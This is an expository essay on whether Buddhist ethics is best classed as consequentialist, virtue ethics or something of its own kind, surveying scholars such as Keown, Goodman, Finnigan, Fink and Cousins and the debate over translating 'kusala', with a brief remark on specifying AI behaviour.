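# Whether Buddhist ethics is consequentialist, virtue-based or of its own kind, and what follows for AI

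## What is being classified, and what are the options?

Buddhism began in northern India around the fifth century BCE with the teaching of Siddhartha Gautama, known as the Buddha, or "awakened one". Buddhist ethics is the tradition's guidance on how to live. It includes rules of conduct, traits of character worth cultivating, and advice about the results of kind and cruel acts. Buddhist writers discussed all of these at length but almost never explained which of them accounts for the rest. Scholars have disputed this since the early 1990s. Some hold that Buddhist ethics rests on the goodness of outcomes, some that it rests on good character, and some doubt that any category from Western philosophy fits it.

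Someone could copy Buddhist rules, virtues and aims into an AI system's specification (a document or training target that states how the system should behave) without taking a side in this dispute. But the system would then have no guidance when keeping a rule leads to a worse outcome, which is when the rival readings imply different actions.

### The teachings

Two branches of Buddhism figure in the debate. Theravāda is the main form in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, and its scriptures are in Pali. Mahāyāna emerged around the start of the common era and is the main form in East Asia. Its Indian authors wrote mostly in Sanskrit, and the Vajrayāna Buddhism of Tibet grew out of it. Both branches accept the four noble truths, which the Buddha set out in his first sermon.

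Damien Keown's *Buddhist Ethics* (2022) compares the Four Noble Truths to a medical examination. The diagnosis is that life involves *dukkha*, which translators usually render as "suffering", though it also covers unease and the unsatisfactoriness of things that cannot last. The cause is craving for pleasure, for continued existence, or for the destruction of what one dislikes. The prognosis is good because suffering ends when craving ends, a state Buddhists call nirvana. The treatment is the eightfold path. Keown warns against reading "craving" as all desire. A chain-smoker's urge for the next cigarette is craving, but the wish to quit is not. Without some such distinction, nobody could coherently want suffering to end.

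In other passages the Buddha traces suffering to three "poisons": greed, hatred and delusion. Nirvana literally means "blowing out", and its simplest definition is the end of these three. The goal of the path can therefore be described in terms of welfare, as the end of suffering, or in terms of character, as the end of greed, hatred and delusion. Much of the modern dispute is about which description explains the other.

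The eightfold path combines three trainings: morality (right speech, action and livelihood), mental discipline (right effort, mindfulness and meditation) and wisdom (right view and resolve). A practitioner develops all eight factors together, and Keown stresses that they are not stages to complete and leave behind. Moral conduct both supports the other trainings and improves with them.

In Buddhism, morality matters beyond the present life because of karma and rebirth. The word "karma" means action, but the Buddha used it more narrowly, telling his monks that what he called karma was "intention". In one discourse a follower of Jainism, a rival movement of the same period, ranks bodily deeds as the gravest source of bad karma, and the Buddha replies that mental acts are graver. A Buddhist who treads on an ant therefore incurs bad karma only if it was on purpose. The code of monastic law includes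 the case of a monk who threw himself from a height to end his own life, landed on a basket maker and killed him. Under the code, the monk had not broken the rule against taking human life.

Karma takes effect in this life or a later one. Beings who act from greed, hatred or delusion tend to be reborn in the hells, as hungry ghosts tormented by appetite, or as animals, while better motives lead to human or heavenly lives. According to the doctrine of no-self, a person is a changing stream of events, so no soul passes from one life to the next. Karma is not fate, either. The Buddha rejected the view that past deeds cause everything a person feels, and attributed some illnesses to ordinary physical causes. Good deeds produce merit (*puñña*), the power to bring about future well-being, but Keown points out that a person who is generous only for the sake of merit is acting from greed, and so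 gains little of it.

Lay Buddhists voluntarily undertake five basic precepts: to refrain from killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxication. Monks and nuns accept a much longer code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* also describes a list of ten bad courses of action. The list includes everything the five precepts prohibit except intoxication, and adds divisive, harsh and idle speech, covetousness, malice and wrong view. A person can commit the last three without moving or speaking.

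Buddhists look to two figures as models, the arahant and the bodhisattva. An arahant has reached liberation and will not be reborn. A bodhisattva vows to become a Buddha for the benefit of all beings, and trains in six "perfections": generosity, moral discipline, patience, perseverance, meditation and wisdom. Most Theravāda practitioners aspire to become arahants, while serious Mahāyāna practitioners take the bodhisattva vow. Mahāyāna authors accused those on the arahant's path of caring only for themselves, which seems unfair because Theravāda Buddhists also cultivate the four immeasurable attitudes. Loving-kindness is the wish that others be happy, compassion is the wish that they be free of suffering, and joy is the capacity to delight in their happiness and good qualities. Equanimity is a steady and impartial way of seeing that lets a practitioner extend the other three attitudes to everyone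 equally.

### Three answers to one question

Western philosophers usually sort moral theories into three families. Keown introduces them by asking why a woman who borrowed a small sum from Tom yesterday, and promised to return it today, should do so.

A deontologist holds that some duties or prohibitions bind whatever the outcome. For example, a promise creates a duty to keep it, whether or not keeping it makes anyone happier. Immanuel Kant is the best-known defender of this approach.

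For a consequentialist, only the goodness of outcomes ultimately makes acts, rules or traits right. On this view, the reasons to repay Tom are that he will be pleased, the friendship will survive, he may lend again, and everyone gains from living among people who pay their debts. Utilitarianism, the classical version, measures outcomes by happiness or well-being.

Virtue ethics, which descends from Aristotle, treats good character as the basic moral notion and explains right action through it. A just person repays Tom because keeping the money would be unfair to him, and she does so gladly, without having to remind herself of a duty or add up benefits. Aristotle thought such a life is also a flourishing one, but the just person does not repay Tom in order to flourish.

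All three would repay Tom. Their answers can differ if Tom is rich and has forgotten the loan, and a neighbour, Harry, has no money for food. A consequentialist who judges each act by its results will give the money to Harry, unless the damage to trust would be worse than Harry's hunger. A strict deontologist will repay Tom. A virtue ethicist will ask what someone both just and generous would do, and may need to know more about Tom and Harry before answering.

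Another distinction cuts across these families. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a telephone call to a friend. Let *p* be any person and *A* any act. There are two principles that might lie behind the call:

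- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.

Under the agent-neutral principle, a stranger would do as well as the friend. The agent-relative principle refers to the person who has the reason, so your friends give you reasons that they do not give me. Utilitarianism is agent-neutral and egoism is agent-relative, but an agent-relative aim need not be selfish. Caring for one's own children is an agent-relative aim. A strict rule against killing is also agent-relative if it tells each person not to kill even when one killing would prevent two others.

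Buddhist practitioners have different final aims if each seeks his or her own liberation, but they share one aim if everyone seeks the release of all beings. Keown accordingly finds early Buddhism closer to an agent-relative ethic of self-perfection and Mahāyāna closer to an agent-neutral one. But conduct alone is poor evidence of a practitioner's final aim. A bodhisattva also spends a great deal of time on his own patience and wisdom, because he cannot help others much without them, so an observer who watched only the training could easily mistake the means for the aim.

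### Factors and foundations

The same difficulty affects the whole classification, and the American philosopher Shelly Kagan offers the clearest way to state it. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes someone drowning whom you can reach only by boat. Rowing out would save a life, which counts in favour of doing it. If the only boat belongs to somebody else, the theft counts against it. If the person in the water is your wife, that may count too. Kagan uses the term "factors" for features like these, which make an act right or wrong. He groups the plausible ones under good results, general constraints such as the ban on harming people, special obligations such as promises, and options, which permit people to pursue their own projects even when they could do more good elsewhere.

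A foundation is whatever explains why those factors count. Some philosophers say they count because rational bargainers would agree to them, others because an impartial and fully informed observer would approve of them. People can agree on the whole list of factors and still disagree, or be undecided, about the foundation.

The two levels can diverge widely, as they do in rule consequentialism, which in Kagan's terms is deontological about factors and consequentialist about foundations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), its defenders select rules solely by the goodness of their consequences and then use the rules to determine which acts are wrong. George Berkeley, arguably the first of them, wrote in 1712 that "the rule is framed with respect to the good of mankind", but that daily practice should follow the rule itself. A rule consequentialist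 who owes Tom money therefore pays him without considering Harry, provided that the best rule about debts has no exception for such cases. She will give her promise as the reason for paying, and will mention the benefits of a society in which people keep promises only if asked why promises bind.

Kagan observes that theories also differ in what they evaluate first, whether acts, rules, motives or character traits, and he takes virtue theory to be the claim that traits come first. Understood that way, it is compatible with consequentialism, since one could rank traits by the happiness they produce. Mark Siderits has proposed that Buddhism combines the two in this way, a view he calls aretaic consequentialism. Virtue ethics rivals consequentialism only if it claims that good character explains why acts are right and that the value of good character does not depend on its results.

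### Why the texts do not decide it

Buddhist literature contains many rules, virtues and appeals to consequences, and each has led some readers to classify Buddhist ethics too quickly. For example, Winston King, an American scholar who studied Buddhism in Burma, reported that most Theravāda Buddhists, if asked, would affirm the precepts as universally valid, so that killing any creature is wrong in every situation. That position sounds deontological, but a rule consequentialist would also hold it if she thought that a rule without exceptions prevents the most suffering, and a virtue ethicist could hold it on the ground that nobody kills deliberately without some hatred or delusion.

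Passages about consequences don't settle the question either. In one early discourse the Buddha advises his son Rāhula to ask, before acting, whether the act would lead to affliction for himself, for others or for both. An act that would is "an unwholesome bodily action with painful consequences", and Rāhula should not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes such passages to suggest a consequentialist foundation, which is a natural reading. But Kagan distinguishes the features by which people recognise a wrong act from those that make it wrong. Affliction might be what makes the act unwholesome, or it might be a reliable sign that the greed or hatred behind the act makes it so. The long lists of virtues are also compatible with consequentialism, since any consequentialist who believes that greed and hatred cause most suffering will want people to get rid of both.

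Better evidence would come from passages in which an author explains why a rule or virtue matters, or says what to do when a rule conflicts with a good result. Belief in karma makes real conflicts rare. If acts meant to harm others bring the agent misery and acts meant to help bring happiness, what is best for the agent and what is best for everyone will nearly always coincide, so the two foundations support the same way of life. Adapting a question from Plato, Keown asks whether an act is good because good karma follows it, or whether good karma follows because the act was already good. He finds no Buddhist thinker who posed the question in these terms.

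Keown thinks the question has an answer. He argues that nirvana is valuable either as a state of virtue or as freedom from suffering, and that "one or other must be foundational". That "must" is too strong, since Kagan allows for several foundations side by side and notes that some philosophers deny that moral factors have any foundation. The claim that Buddhist ethics has a single foundation is a hypothesis, and some of the scholars in this debate reject it.

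### A modern question

Sanskrit, Pali and Tibetan have no word that exactly matches "ethics". The usual candidate, *śīla*, is closer to moral discipline, the settled disposition to keep rules one has undertaken. It is unclear whether Buddhist thinkers had a concept of moral obligation. They had no technical terms for the difference between being valuable in itself and being valuable as a means, although a modern reader can often see that difference in their arguments.

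They didn't treat moral theory as a subject either. Keown found hard cases in monastic law when he surveyed the early literature, but the lawyers dealt with them only as far as the monastery required. Buddhaghosa, the great fifth-century Theravāda commentator, devoted about seven percent of his *Path of Purification* to morality. Students at India's monastic universities, such as Nālandā, probably learned grammar, logic, Buddhist philosophy, monastic law, and practical arts including medicine, but nobody seems to have taught them to compare accounts of what makes an act right.

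The philosopher Christopher Gowans suggests that Buddhists saw no need for moral theory in order to live well or reach enlightenment. Keown is unconvinced, because Christians also put practice before theory and still developed moral philosophy, and because Buddhist scholastics debated questions that had little to do with ending suffering, such as how long momentary events last. He speculates instead that Indian philosophers in general left the subject alone, that rule by kings gave little occasion for public argument about justice, and that educated monks concentrated on the needs of their own community.

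Classifying Buddhist ethics in Western terms risks being unfair. Ninian Smart, a British scholar of religion, remarked that anyone who searched Western ethics for dharma and karma would soon conclude that the West had no ethics. Keown concedes that the concepts differ but holds that the problems are shared, since Buddhists also need to explain why we owe anything to other people. A few Buddhists came close to explaining this, above all Śāntideva, an Indian monk of the seventh and eighth centuries whose writings have become a main source of evidence in the modern debate.

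That debate took its present form in 1992, when Keown's *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* argued that Theravāda ethics resembles Aristotle's. In 1996 Charles Hallisey replied that Theravāda Buddhists followed no single theory and were particularists, who judge each case on its own terms. Siderits set out his aretaic consequentialism in 2007, and in 2009 Charles Goodman's *Consequences of Compassion* gave the fullest defence of the consequentialist reading, counting virtue as well as happiness among the goods to promote. By July of that year the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom was describing a "small academic cottage industry", mostly a contest between Keown's position and Goodman's, with Justin Whitaker almost alone in suspecting that a deontological reading was possible. Others have since tried to avoid choosing between the two positions. Jay Garfield argues that Buddhist ethics is about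 transforming how we experience the world, and Peter Harvey argues that it is of its own kind. Javier Hidalgo argued in 2022 that what a person ought to do depends on how far along the path that person is. In his view, a beginner has reason to work on her own virtues, while someone who has seen through the belief in a self will treat all suffering as equally bad, wherever it occurs.

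## Is Buddhist ethics a virtue ethics like Aristotle's?

Keown begins his case for the comparison with Aristotle in *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* (1992) by arguing that nirvana has the same role in Buddhism as *eudaimonia* has in Aristotle's ethics. Translators render *eudaimonia* as "happiness" or "flourishing". Keown explains that the word describes how a life is going as a whole, so a flourishing person can still be unhappy at times. He thought both goals meet three conditions, which are quoted by Amod Lele, who writes the blog Love of All Wisdom. People desire the goal for its own sake, they desire everything else for the sake of it, and they never choose it for the sake of anything further.

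According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keown holds that the virtues derive their value from nirvana, either as means to it or as parts of the awakened life. Antibiotics are a means to health, so patients stop taking them once the infection clears, but they still need sound lungs, which are part of health. If nirvana is the ending of greed, hatred and delusion, then generosity and kindness seem more like parts of the awakened life than means that can be dropped once it is reached.

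On this view an arahant does not leave ethics behind. Some readers have thought otherwise, because the Pali scriptures describe arahants as having abandoned both merit and evil deeds. Keown answers that these words refer to acts whose karma leads to another life, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading as convincing. Since an arahant will not be reborn, even his kindest acts cannot have that effect. The scriptures also list breaking any of the first four precepts among the things an awakened person cannot do.

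Later Theravāda commentators held that an arahant's volitions are "functional", neither good nor bad. In his 2022 book Keown rejects this as a departure from the early discourses. He places everyone, including the Buddha, on a single continuum, and thinks arahants differ from other people only in that they always act well. He concludes that they continue to earn merit, which he admits is surprising. There is good evidence that arahants act well, but it shows only that virtue continues after the path ends, as a habit can outlast its purpose. The definition of nirvana as the end of the three poisons supports Keown better, because it makes a certain character part of the goal.

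### Karma and character

In *Karma, Character, and Consequentialism*, Keown (1996) argues against scholars who, for much of the twentieth century, took the doctrine of karma as a sign that Buddhist ethics was utilitarian. He quotes several of them, beginning with J. B. Pratt, who in 1928 found "the principle of utilitarianism" in the Buddha's teaching. They reasoned that good deeds bring happiness and Buddhists do them for that reason, so happiness must be what makes them good. Keown replied that this confuses the claim that acts have consequences, which nearly everyone accepts, with the consequentialist claim that the consequences make an act right.

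Buddhist sources advise against misdeeds even in dreams, because dream misdeeds strengthen the tendency to commit real ones. Roy Perrett concluded in 1987 that Buddhism judges acts by both intention and consequences, and so does not fit Western categories. Keown thought Perrett had considered too few categories, because Aristotle and traditional Christian writers also cared about motives and the fruits of a good life, and they were neither Kantians nor utilitarians.

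Keown's account of karma uses a distinction from a study by Bruce Reichenbach. *Phalas* are the fruits of an act, such as wealth or illness. *Saṃskāras* are the dispositions that an act leaves in the person who did it, so that someone who has lied finds the next lie easier. Reichenbach believed that karma must work through both, since changes in character cannot explain everything that later happens to a person. Keown argued that dispositions are enough. In his view, they act as a kind of "moral DNA" that shapes the body and intellect of the next life and draws the newborn to a family of similar character. These circumstances of birth then largely determine the person's health, looks and social standing.

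The hardest case for Keown is the death of Moggallāna, a leading disciple of the Buddha. In a commentary, thieves tear him limb from limb because, in an earlier life, he murdered his blind parents while imitating the sound of robbers. Keown notes that the story is late and fanciful (Moggallāna escapes once through a keyhole), and that in another version he spares his parents. Moggallāna also eludes the thieves for two months and then stops trying, which Keown attributes to remorse. That explanation is ingenious, but the storyteller mentions only the "compelling force" of the old deed, not remorse.

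Even if Keown is right about karma, his account does little to show that Buddhist ethics is a virtue ethics. He himself calls the account a theory of moral causation, which leaves open what makes an act wrong, so a utilitarian could accept all of it. His case against consequentialism therefore depends on a separate argument with Philip Ivanhoe, who had described early Confucian ethics as "character consequentialism" and counted virtue among the goods that acts should produce.

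Keown objected, mistakenly, that a consequentialist can value virtue only as a means to something else. Consequentialists can disagree about what is good, and some treat virtue as an outcome to promote for its own sake. Keown also imagined an emperor who deceives his people to keep the peace and never reveals the deception. If the emperor acted rightly, Keown argued, character has no value of its own, and if he acted wrongly, consequences have no priority. But someone who values both could think that peace was worth the damage to the emperor's character in one case and not in another.

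A better objection is that nobody knows how to do this weighing. Keown asks how a Buddhist could compare the knowledge gained from one action with the compassion gained from another, and he holds that Buddhist values have no common measure. This is a problem for anyone who wants to maximise a total. A virtue ethicist needs no total, but she still has to choose when wisdom and compassion call for different actions, and Keown's article gives her no method for choosing.

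### The ladder and the dance

Keown's claim that the virtues are parts of nirvana needs a clearer account of how a path can contain its own goal. Finnigan (2017) gives one in *The Nature of a Buddhist Path* by contrasting two ways of understanding the eightfold path.

On the instrumental analysis, each factor of the path is "right" only to the extent that it helps end suffering. Apart from that, compassion and mindfulness have no value. The path is like a ladder that a climber can push away on reaching the top. This analysis suits Buddhists who believe that a Buddha passes entirely beyond action, but then it makes little sense to praise a Buddha's compassion.

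On the constitutive analysis, following the path is like learning to dance gracefully. Grace exists only in the dancing, unlike a prize, which is a separate event that the dancing may or may not bring about. Likewise, nirvana would be the perfection of a way of living, not a later effect of it. Finnigan uses the four immeasurable attitudes as a partial model. Compassion, for example, is a concern about someone's suffering that shows itself in what a person does, so compassionate speech and action are part of the attitude, not side effects of it.

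Both analyses have textual support. Śāntideva asks how past Buddhas can have perfected generosity when poor people still exist, and answers that the perfection is the mental attitude itself. But he also writes in the same work that the greatness of an intention comes from its effect. Finnigan finds a more consistent example of the constitutive view in Dōgen, the thirteenth-century Japanese Zen teacher. As a young monk, Dōgen learned that all beings are already enlightened, and wondered why anyone then needed to practise. He came to believe that people actualise enlightenment in practice and in everyday life, rather than reaching it afterwards as a result of practice.

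The constitutive analysis has trouble accounting for other people's suffering. A person who lives with compassion and equanimity might be free of suffering while her neighbours remain as miserable as before. Finnigan answers with the example of hugging a crying friend. Arguably, you have not comforted your friend unless she feels better, so her relief is part of the completed act. A bodhisattva's act of freeing all beings would then be incomplete until every being was free, which Finnigan makes less strange by dividing the act into many smaller ones. We can describe the act this way, but the friend's relief matters because she was unhappy, whether or not it completes your act.

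Finnigan thinks consequentialist and virtue-ethical theories vary too much to match the first with the instrumental analysis (the ladder) and the second with the constitutive analysis (the dance). Utilitarians who value only pleasure do treat the path as a means to an end, but Goodman's consequentialism fits the constitutive analysis better because it makes virtue a part of well-being. Virtue ethicists also disagree about what makes a trait a virtue. Finnigan therefore proposes to set the labels aside and examine the two analyses directly. She suspects that some versions of the two theories differ only in words.

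Her point damages Keown's case, since the virtues could be parts of nirvana without Buddhist ethics being a virtue ethics. The suspicion that the dispute is only about words seems less well founded, because a consequentialist who values virtue should be willing to corrupt herself slightly if that would make many other people better, while an Aristotelian would normally refuse.

### Where the goodness of an act lies

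A virtue ethicist can also treat good deeds as a means to better character. Fink (2013), in *The Cultivation of Virtue in Buddhist Ethics*, describes an agent-centred virtue ethics in which generous acts are good because they make the giver more generous. He classes this as a form of consequentialism, with the agent's character as the outcome. He prefers an act-centred version, in which a kind act is good because it is kind, even if it has no lasting effect on the person who does it.

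Fink argues that Buddhists evaluate acts in the second way. An act is wholesome if it is wise and has a good motive and a good intention, regardless of how it turns out. Giving a coat to a homeless person on a cold night meets these conditions. Giving a bottle of scotch to a recovering alcoholic does not, even if the giver has warm feelings, and neither does a sincere animal sacrifice.

This account also helps answer Goodman's complaint that virtue ethicists are preoccupied with themselves. Fink replies that someone who gives away her possessions to become generous is not yet acting generously, because she is thinking of her own benefit. People acquire the virtue only by caring about the recipient. He also calls Buddhist ethics "agent-neutral", but he means only that it is impartial, which is weaker than what Parfit meant by the term.

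Fink adapts the trolley problem to argue that consequentialists cannot give intentions their proper weight. Edward is driving a runaway trolley towards five people and can turn it onto a side track where one woman, Edna, is standing. He turns it, but only because he hates Edna and wants her dead. The results are the same as if he had wanted to save the five, yet Fink thinks that any Buddhist would say Edward had done something terrible. A utilitarian might answer that Edward did the right thing and has a bad character. That answer is harder for a Buddhist to give, because the Buddha identified karma with intention, which makes Edward's hatred part of what he did.

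The example is good evidence that intention is one of the factors, in Kagan's sense, that make acts right or wrong in Buddhism. It is weaker evidence about the foundation, because a consequentialist could explain the focus on intention by the harm hatred does, and could recommend that Buddhists keep condemning people like Edward for that reason.

Fink reads the Buddha's advice to Rāhula as a procedure for making decisions, comparable to the Golden Rule, and so denies that it supports the consequentialist reading. He adds that the advice rules out harming one person to benefit several. This relies on a very literal reading, which would also forbid a doctor from setting a broken bone.

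### Which qualities are the virtues?

Aristotle named his virtues, among them courage, temperance, truthfulness and wit. Hanner (2021), in *In Search of Buddhist Virtue*, looks for an equivalent list in Buddhaghosa's *Path of Purification*. He takes his main criteria for a virtue from modern Aristotelians. Julia Annas describes a virtue as a settled disposition to choose well, which brings a person's feelings into line with her choices and includes an understanding of why those choices are right. Philippa Foot holds that virtues correct human weaknesses. People need courage, for example, because they are tempted to run away in fear when they should stay. Hanner also requires that the list include every virtue and nothing else.

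*Sīla*, or moral discipline, is an obvious candidate for virtue. Buddhaghosa defines it as the volition and other mental states of someone who abstains from killing and similar acts. He also notes that people call someone "of happy *sīla*" or "of quarrelsome *sīla*", so he evidently has a disposition in mind. Its function is to stop misconduct, which fits Foot's description. But he also calls it the foundation for wholesome states, and much of his discussion concerns rules, so *sīla* could be either virtue itself or the training that produces it.

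Another candidate for a complete catalogue of Buddhist virtues is a set of thirty-seven factors that contribute to awakening. It combines seven older lists, including the eightfold path, and later commentators treated it as equivalent to the whole path. Hanner rejects it because it contains "faculties", a term that Indian writers also used for the senses. Aristotle did not count such capacities as virtues, because he thought nobody deserves praise for having them. Hanner's argument is not fully convincing, since the faculties in question include mindfulness and wisdom, which Buddhists work hard to develop.

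Keown had chosen a third list, the wholesome mental factors of the Abhidhamma (the scholastic analysis of mind). They include faith, mindfulness and compassion, and several of them directly oppose a vice. Hanner agrees that these factors closely resemble virtues, but he thinks Keown was wrong to rely on this list alone, because it overlaps with the others and omits good qualities found elsewhere.

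Hanner suggests that Buddhists had several lists because they recognised several ways of living well. According to Buddhaghosa, a person with good *sīla* can expect wealth, a good reputation, a calm death and rebirth in a heaven. Someone who cultivates loving-kindness and the other immeasurable attitudes will sleep soundly, have a serene face, and join the god Brahmā in a higher heaven after death. Seven of the factors of awakening lead to nirvana, which Buddhaghosa ranks above everything else. On this view, Keown leaves out the lives most Buddhists hope for when he equates flourishing with nirvana.

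Hanner acknowledges that the lists may instead have multiplied because no Buddhist writer tried to make the terminology uniform, and that some lists have no matching form of flourishing. The lesser kinds of flourishing also fit Aristotle's concept poorly. For Aristotle, flourishing is the final end, but even a fortunate life of *sīla* contains the suffering that Buddhists want to escape. Hanner answers that each kind is a complete end for the person pursuing it at that stage of the path.

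### Is there a human nature to fulfil?

Aristotle thought that what counts as flourishing depends on a thing's nature. A plant flourishes when it flowers and bears fruit, and a human being flourishes by developing distinctively human capacities, above all reason. Keown thinks nirvana fits this pattern. If nirvana fulfils a potential that only human beings have, that would explain why Buddhists consider it so fortunate to be born human.

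Siderits rejects the comparison because of the doctrine of no-self. If a person is only a stream of events, there is ultimately no human nature to fulfil. Gowans replies by appealing to the two truths, the Buddhist distinction between what holds by convention and what holds ultimately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his suggestion that the objection may lose its force if well-being exists at the conventional level. For example, a doctor can tell a healthy patient from a sick one without deciding whether patients are ultimately real.

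Critics often assume that Aristotelians must believe in a permanent self that possesses the virtues. Finnigan also argues that an Aristotelian need only claim that certain traits, once perfected, make up and sustain a good way of living. Similarly, Aristotle's plant can flourish or wither without anyone supposing that it has a self.

Together these replies show that no-self does not refute the Aristotelian reading, but they make it less attractive to anyone who expects Buddhist ethics to rest on ultimate truth. The path is supposed to free people from mistaking convention for reality, so a defender of Gowans's position still has to explain why a merely conventional account of human nature should define the path's goal.

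### Aristotle or the Stoics?

Lele raises a different objection, about which goods belong in a flourishing life. He accepts that Buddhist ethics is a virtue ethics in the broad sense, because Buddhists cultivate dispositions rather than only assessing individual acts. But the Stoics, Epicureans and Confucians also cultivated dispositions, and they disagreed with Aristotle on many points.

On Love of All Wisdom, Lele challenges the second of Keown's conditions, that people desire everything else for the sake of nirvana. Augustine believed something like this about God, since he thought that a proud or curious person is really longing, misguidedly, for God's greatness or knowledge. Lele knows of no classical Buddhist text that treats the desire for money or status as a misdirected desire for nirvana. Buddhists regard such desires as errors about things that cannot last, and as the reason people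 fail to reach nirvana. Keown himself had written of "the replacement of worthless objectives", which suggests that practitioners abandon their old aims rather than fulfil them in a better form.

Aristotle was far more accepting of worldly goods. Lele, following Martha Nussbaum, takes him to say that a flourishing life includes children, a romantic partner, other people's respect and a reasonable standard of living. The Stoics thought virtue was enough and tried to be indifferent to wealth, reputation and health, which lie outside a person's control. Keown notes that their mental exercises resemble Buddhist ones. The Epicureans sought freedom from disturbance. Lele finds nirvana much closer to the Stoic and Epicurean ideals than to Aristotle's, since a monk with no family or property can attain it. The Stoics had no doctrine of rebirth and nothing like final nirvana, but the comparison seems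 right about the value of worldly goods in the early Buddhist texts.

Keown later gave these goods a larger place in his account of well-being. In 1996 he described health, wealth and long life as side effects of the moral life. In the 2022 book, he divides well-being into virtue, for which he uses the disputed term *kusala*, and welfare, which comes from merit (*puñña*). Virtue includes moral character and wisdom. Welfare covers goods such as health, wealth, pleasure, beauty and friendship, which matter because human beings have bodies and live in communities. Virtue is still primary, but Keown argues that nirvana must include welfare if it is supreme well-being.

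This brings Buddhism much closer to Aristotle, but it revises what most Buddhists have meant by nirvana. Keown reports that the orthodox view makes nirvana a state of virtue alone, and he warns students that his interpretation departs from tradition. Lele had already suggested that modern Buddhists might do well to see nirvana as flourishing, provided they admitted that the idea was new. He had also proposed that merit is closer than nirvana to Aristotle's concept of flourishing, because it connects virtue with worldly goods. But merit is not a final end, since a Buddhist can want it for the sake of nirvana.

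The revision also brings Keown closer to his main opponent, Goodman. Keown says that Goodman's two goods, virtue and worldly happiness, seem to capture the two dimensions of well-being in Buddhism. They now largely agree about what is good for people, but disagree about whether an act is right because it produces as much of that good as possible for everyone.

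## Does "kusala" mean skilful or wholesome?

Keown's division of well-being into virtue and welfare depends on how he translates two Pali words. He takes *kusala* to mean "virtuous" or morally good, and *puñña* to mean the good fortune that virtue brings. Many translators render *kusala* as "skilful", and others as "wholesome". In *Good or Skilful?* (1996), Lance Cousins defended the link with skill by arguing that *kusala* meant "produced by wisdom" in early Buddhist literature.

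The choice of translation matters because a skill is usually valued for what it produces. A potter's skill, for example, would be worth little if nobody wanted pots. Keown argues that if *kusala* means skill, then nirvana is a product of the path as a pot is a product of the potter's skill, and Buddhist ethics is consequentialist. "Virtuous" and "wholesome" suggest that the act or state of mind is good in itself.

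### Keown's case against "skilful"

Keown compares *kusala* to the English word "good". We can speak of good digestion, a good deed and a good craftsman without meaning that all three are good in the same way. Speakers of Pali likewise used *kusala* to ask after someone's health, to praise a gift, and to describe an expert chariot maker. "Skilful" fits only the last of these uses, which implies nothing about the chariot maker's morals. Keown adds that English speakers don't call helping an old lady across the street a "skilful deed".

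Keown also asks why "skilful" became popular. The first English translators used ordinary moral words such as "good" and "righteous". I. B. Horner replaced them with "skilful" in her translations of the 1950s, and Keown suspects that she wanted to distance Buddhism from Christian talk of divine commands. His evidence is that she rejected Christianity and once called herself "a firm disciple of Kant". But Kant sharply distinguished rules of skill from moral rules, so a disciple of his had little reason to choose this word. We also cannot learn what *kusala* meant in ancient India from Horner's motives.

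Keown's argument about pots is more serious, but Cousins denies that "skilful" implies utilitarianism, because people can value skill, especially wisdom, for more than its usefulness. Some skills, such as dancing, also have no product separate from the activity. Peter Harvey (2011), in *An analysis of factors related to the kusala/akusala quality of actions*, translates a Theravāda commentary that illustrates the "skilled" sense of *kusala* with women trained in singing and dancing. Finnigan also uses dancing to explain how a path can contain its own goal. Someone who translates *kusala* as "skilful" can therefore still hold that the virtues are parts of nirvana.

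### The word in canon and commentary

Buddhaghosa listed five senses of *kusala*: healthy, blameless, produced by skill, free from distress, and bringing pleasant results. Commentators explained the "skill" in this list as wisdom, but Theravāda scholastics also applied *kusala* to some states of mind that involve no knowledge. One commentator answered this difficulty by saying that the word still applies, just as people call something a palm-leaf fan even when it is made of another material. Cousins concludes that most commentators understood *kusala* simply as "good", but he thinks this broad meaning developed late.

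He found more than thirty passages in the canon in which *kusala* means proficient at an art or craft, and about twice as many in which it means expert, clever or wise. Even the passages about crafts often lead to a point about wisdom or meditation. In one, the Buddha remembers a past life as a wheelwright. He spent nearly six months on one wheel and six days on another, and the second wheel fell over when it stopped rolling. He says he was *kusala* in the flaws of wood then, and is now *kusala* in the flaws of body, speech and mind. Keown cites this story to show that craftsmanship and virtue are separate attributes. They are, but the Buddha uses the same word for his skill with wood and his understanding of conduct, and he invites his listeners to compare them.

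Cousins relies most on the many passages about *kusala* states. In one, a monk who hides an offence while the community recites its rules is telling a deliberate lie, which is an obstacle to deep meditation and to *kusala* states. In another, a disciple lists the *kusala* states that the Buddha teaches as the thirty-seven factors of awakening. Cousins argues that "good states" is misleading here because English readers will think first of everyday ethics. He admits that many other passages are ambiguous.

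His history of the word begins with a Sanskrit term for "intelligent", which he connects with a Gothic word for the mind. Brahmins applied it to experts in ritual. Early Buddhists applied it to skill in meditation and in the conduct that supports meditation, and later Buddhists extended it to good things in general. Lambert Schmithausen argued in 2013 for nearly the reverse order. According to Keown, who accepts his view, Schmithausen took the original Buddhist sense to be "beneficial" or "wholesome" and regarded "produced by skill" as a later scholastic explanation.

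Harvey's position seems the safest. He accepts that "skilful" is part of the meaning in the early discourses but finds the evidence for it no stronger than for "wholesome". Cousins himself found that when *kusala* appears among related terms, the word for "blameless" is nearly always there too, usually right beside it, which supports Harvey. Schmithausen's view also helps Keown less than it seems to, because he explains "beneficial" as good "for somebody, or for attaining a certain benefit", which sounds as much like a means to an end as "skilful" does.

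### What the arahant gives up

*Puñña* originally meant good fortune. Brahmins came to use it for the rites supposed to secure good fortune, and Buddhists then taught that generosity, moral discipline and meditation secure it instead. Cousins prefers "fortune-bringing action" to the usual translation, "merit", because "merit" implies that the person deserves a reward. Keown wants to keep that implication because he regards karma as a moral law.

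The same gift can be both *kusala* and *puñña*. Keown compares this to theft, which is both immoral and criminal, although the two words mean different things. Harvey explains that someone who thinks of a gift as *puñña* looks ahead to the happiness it will bring, while someone who thinks of it as *kusala* attends to the act, its motives and its effect on character.

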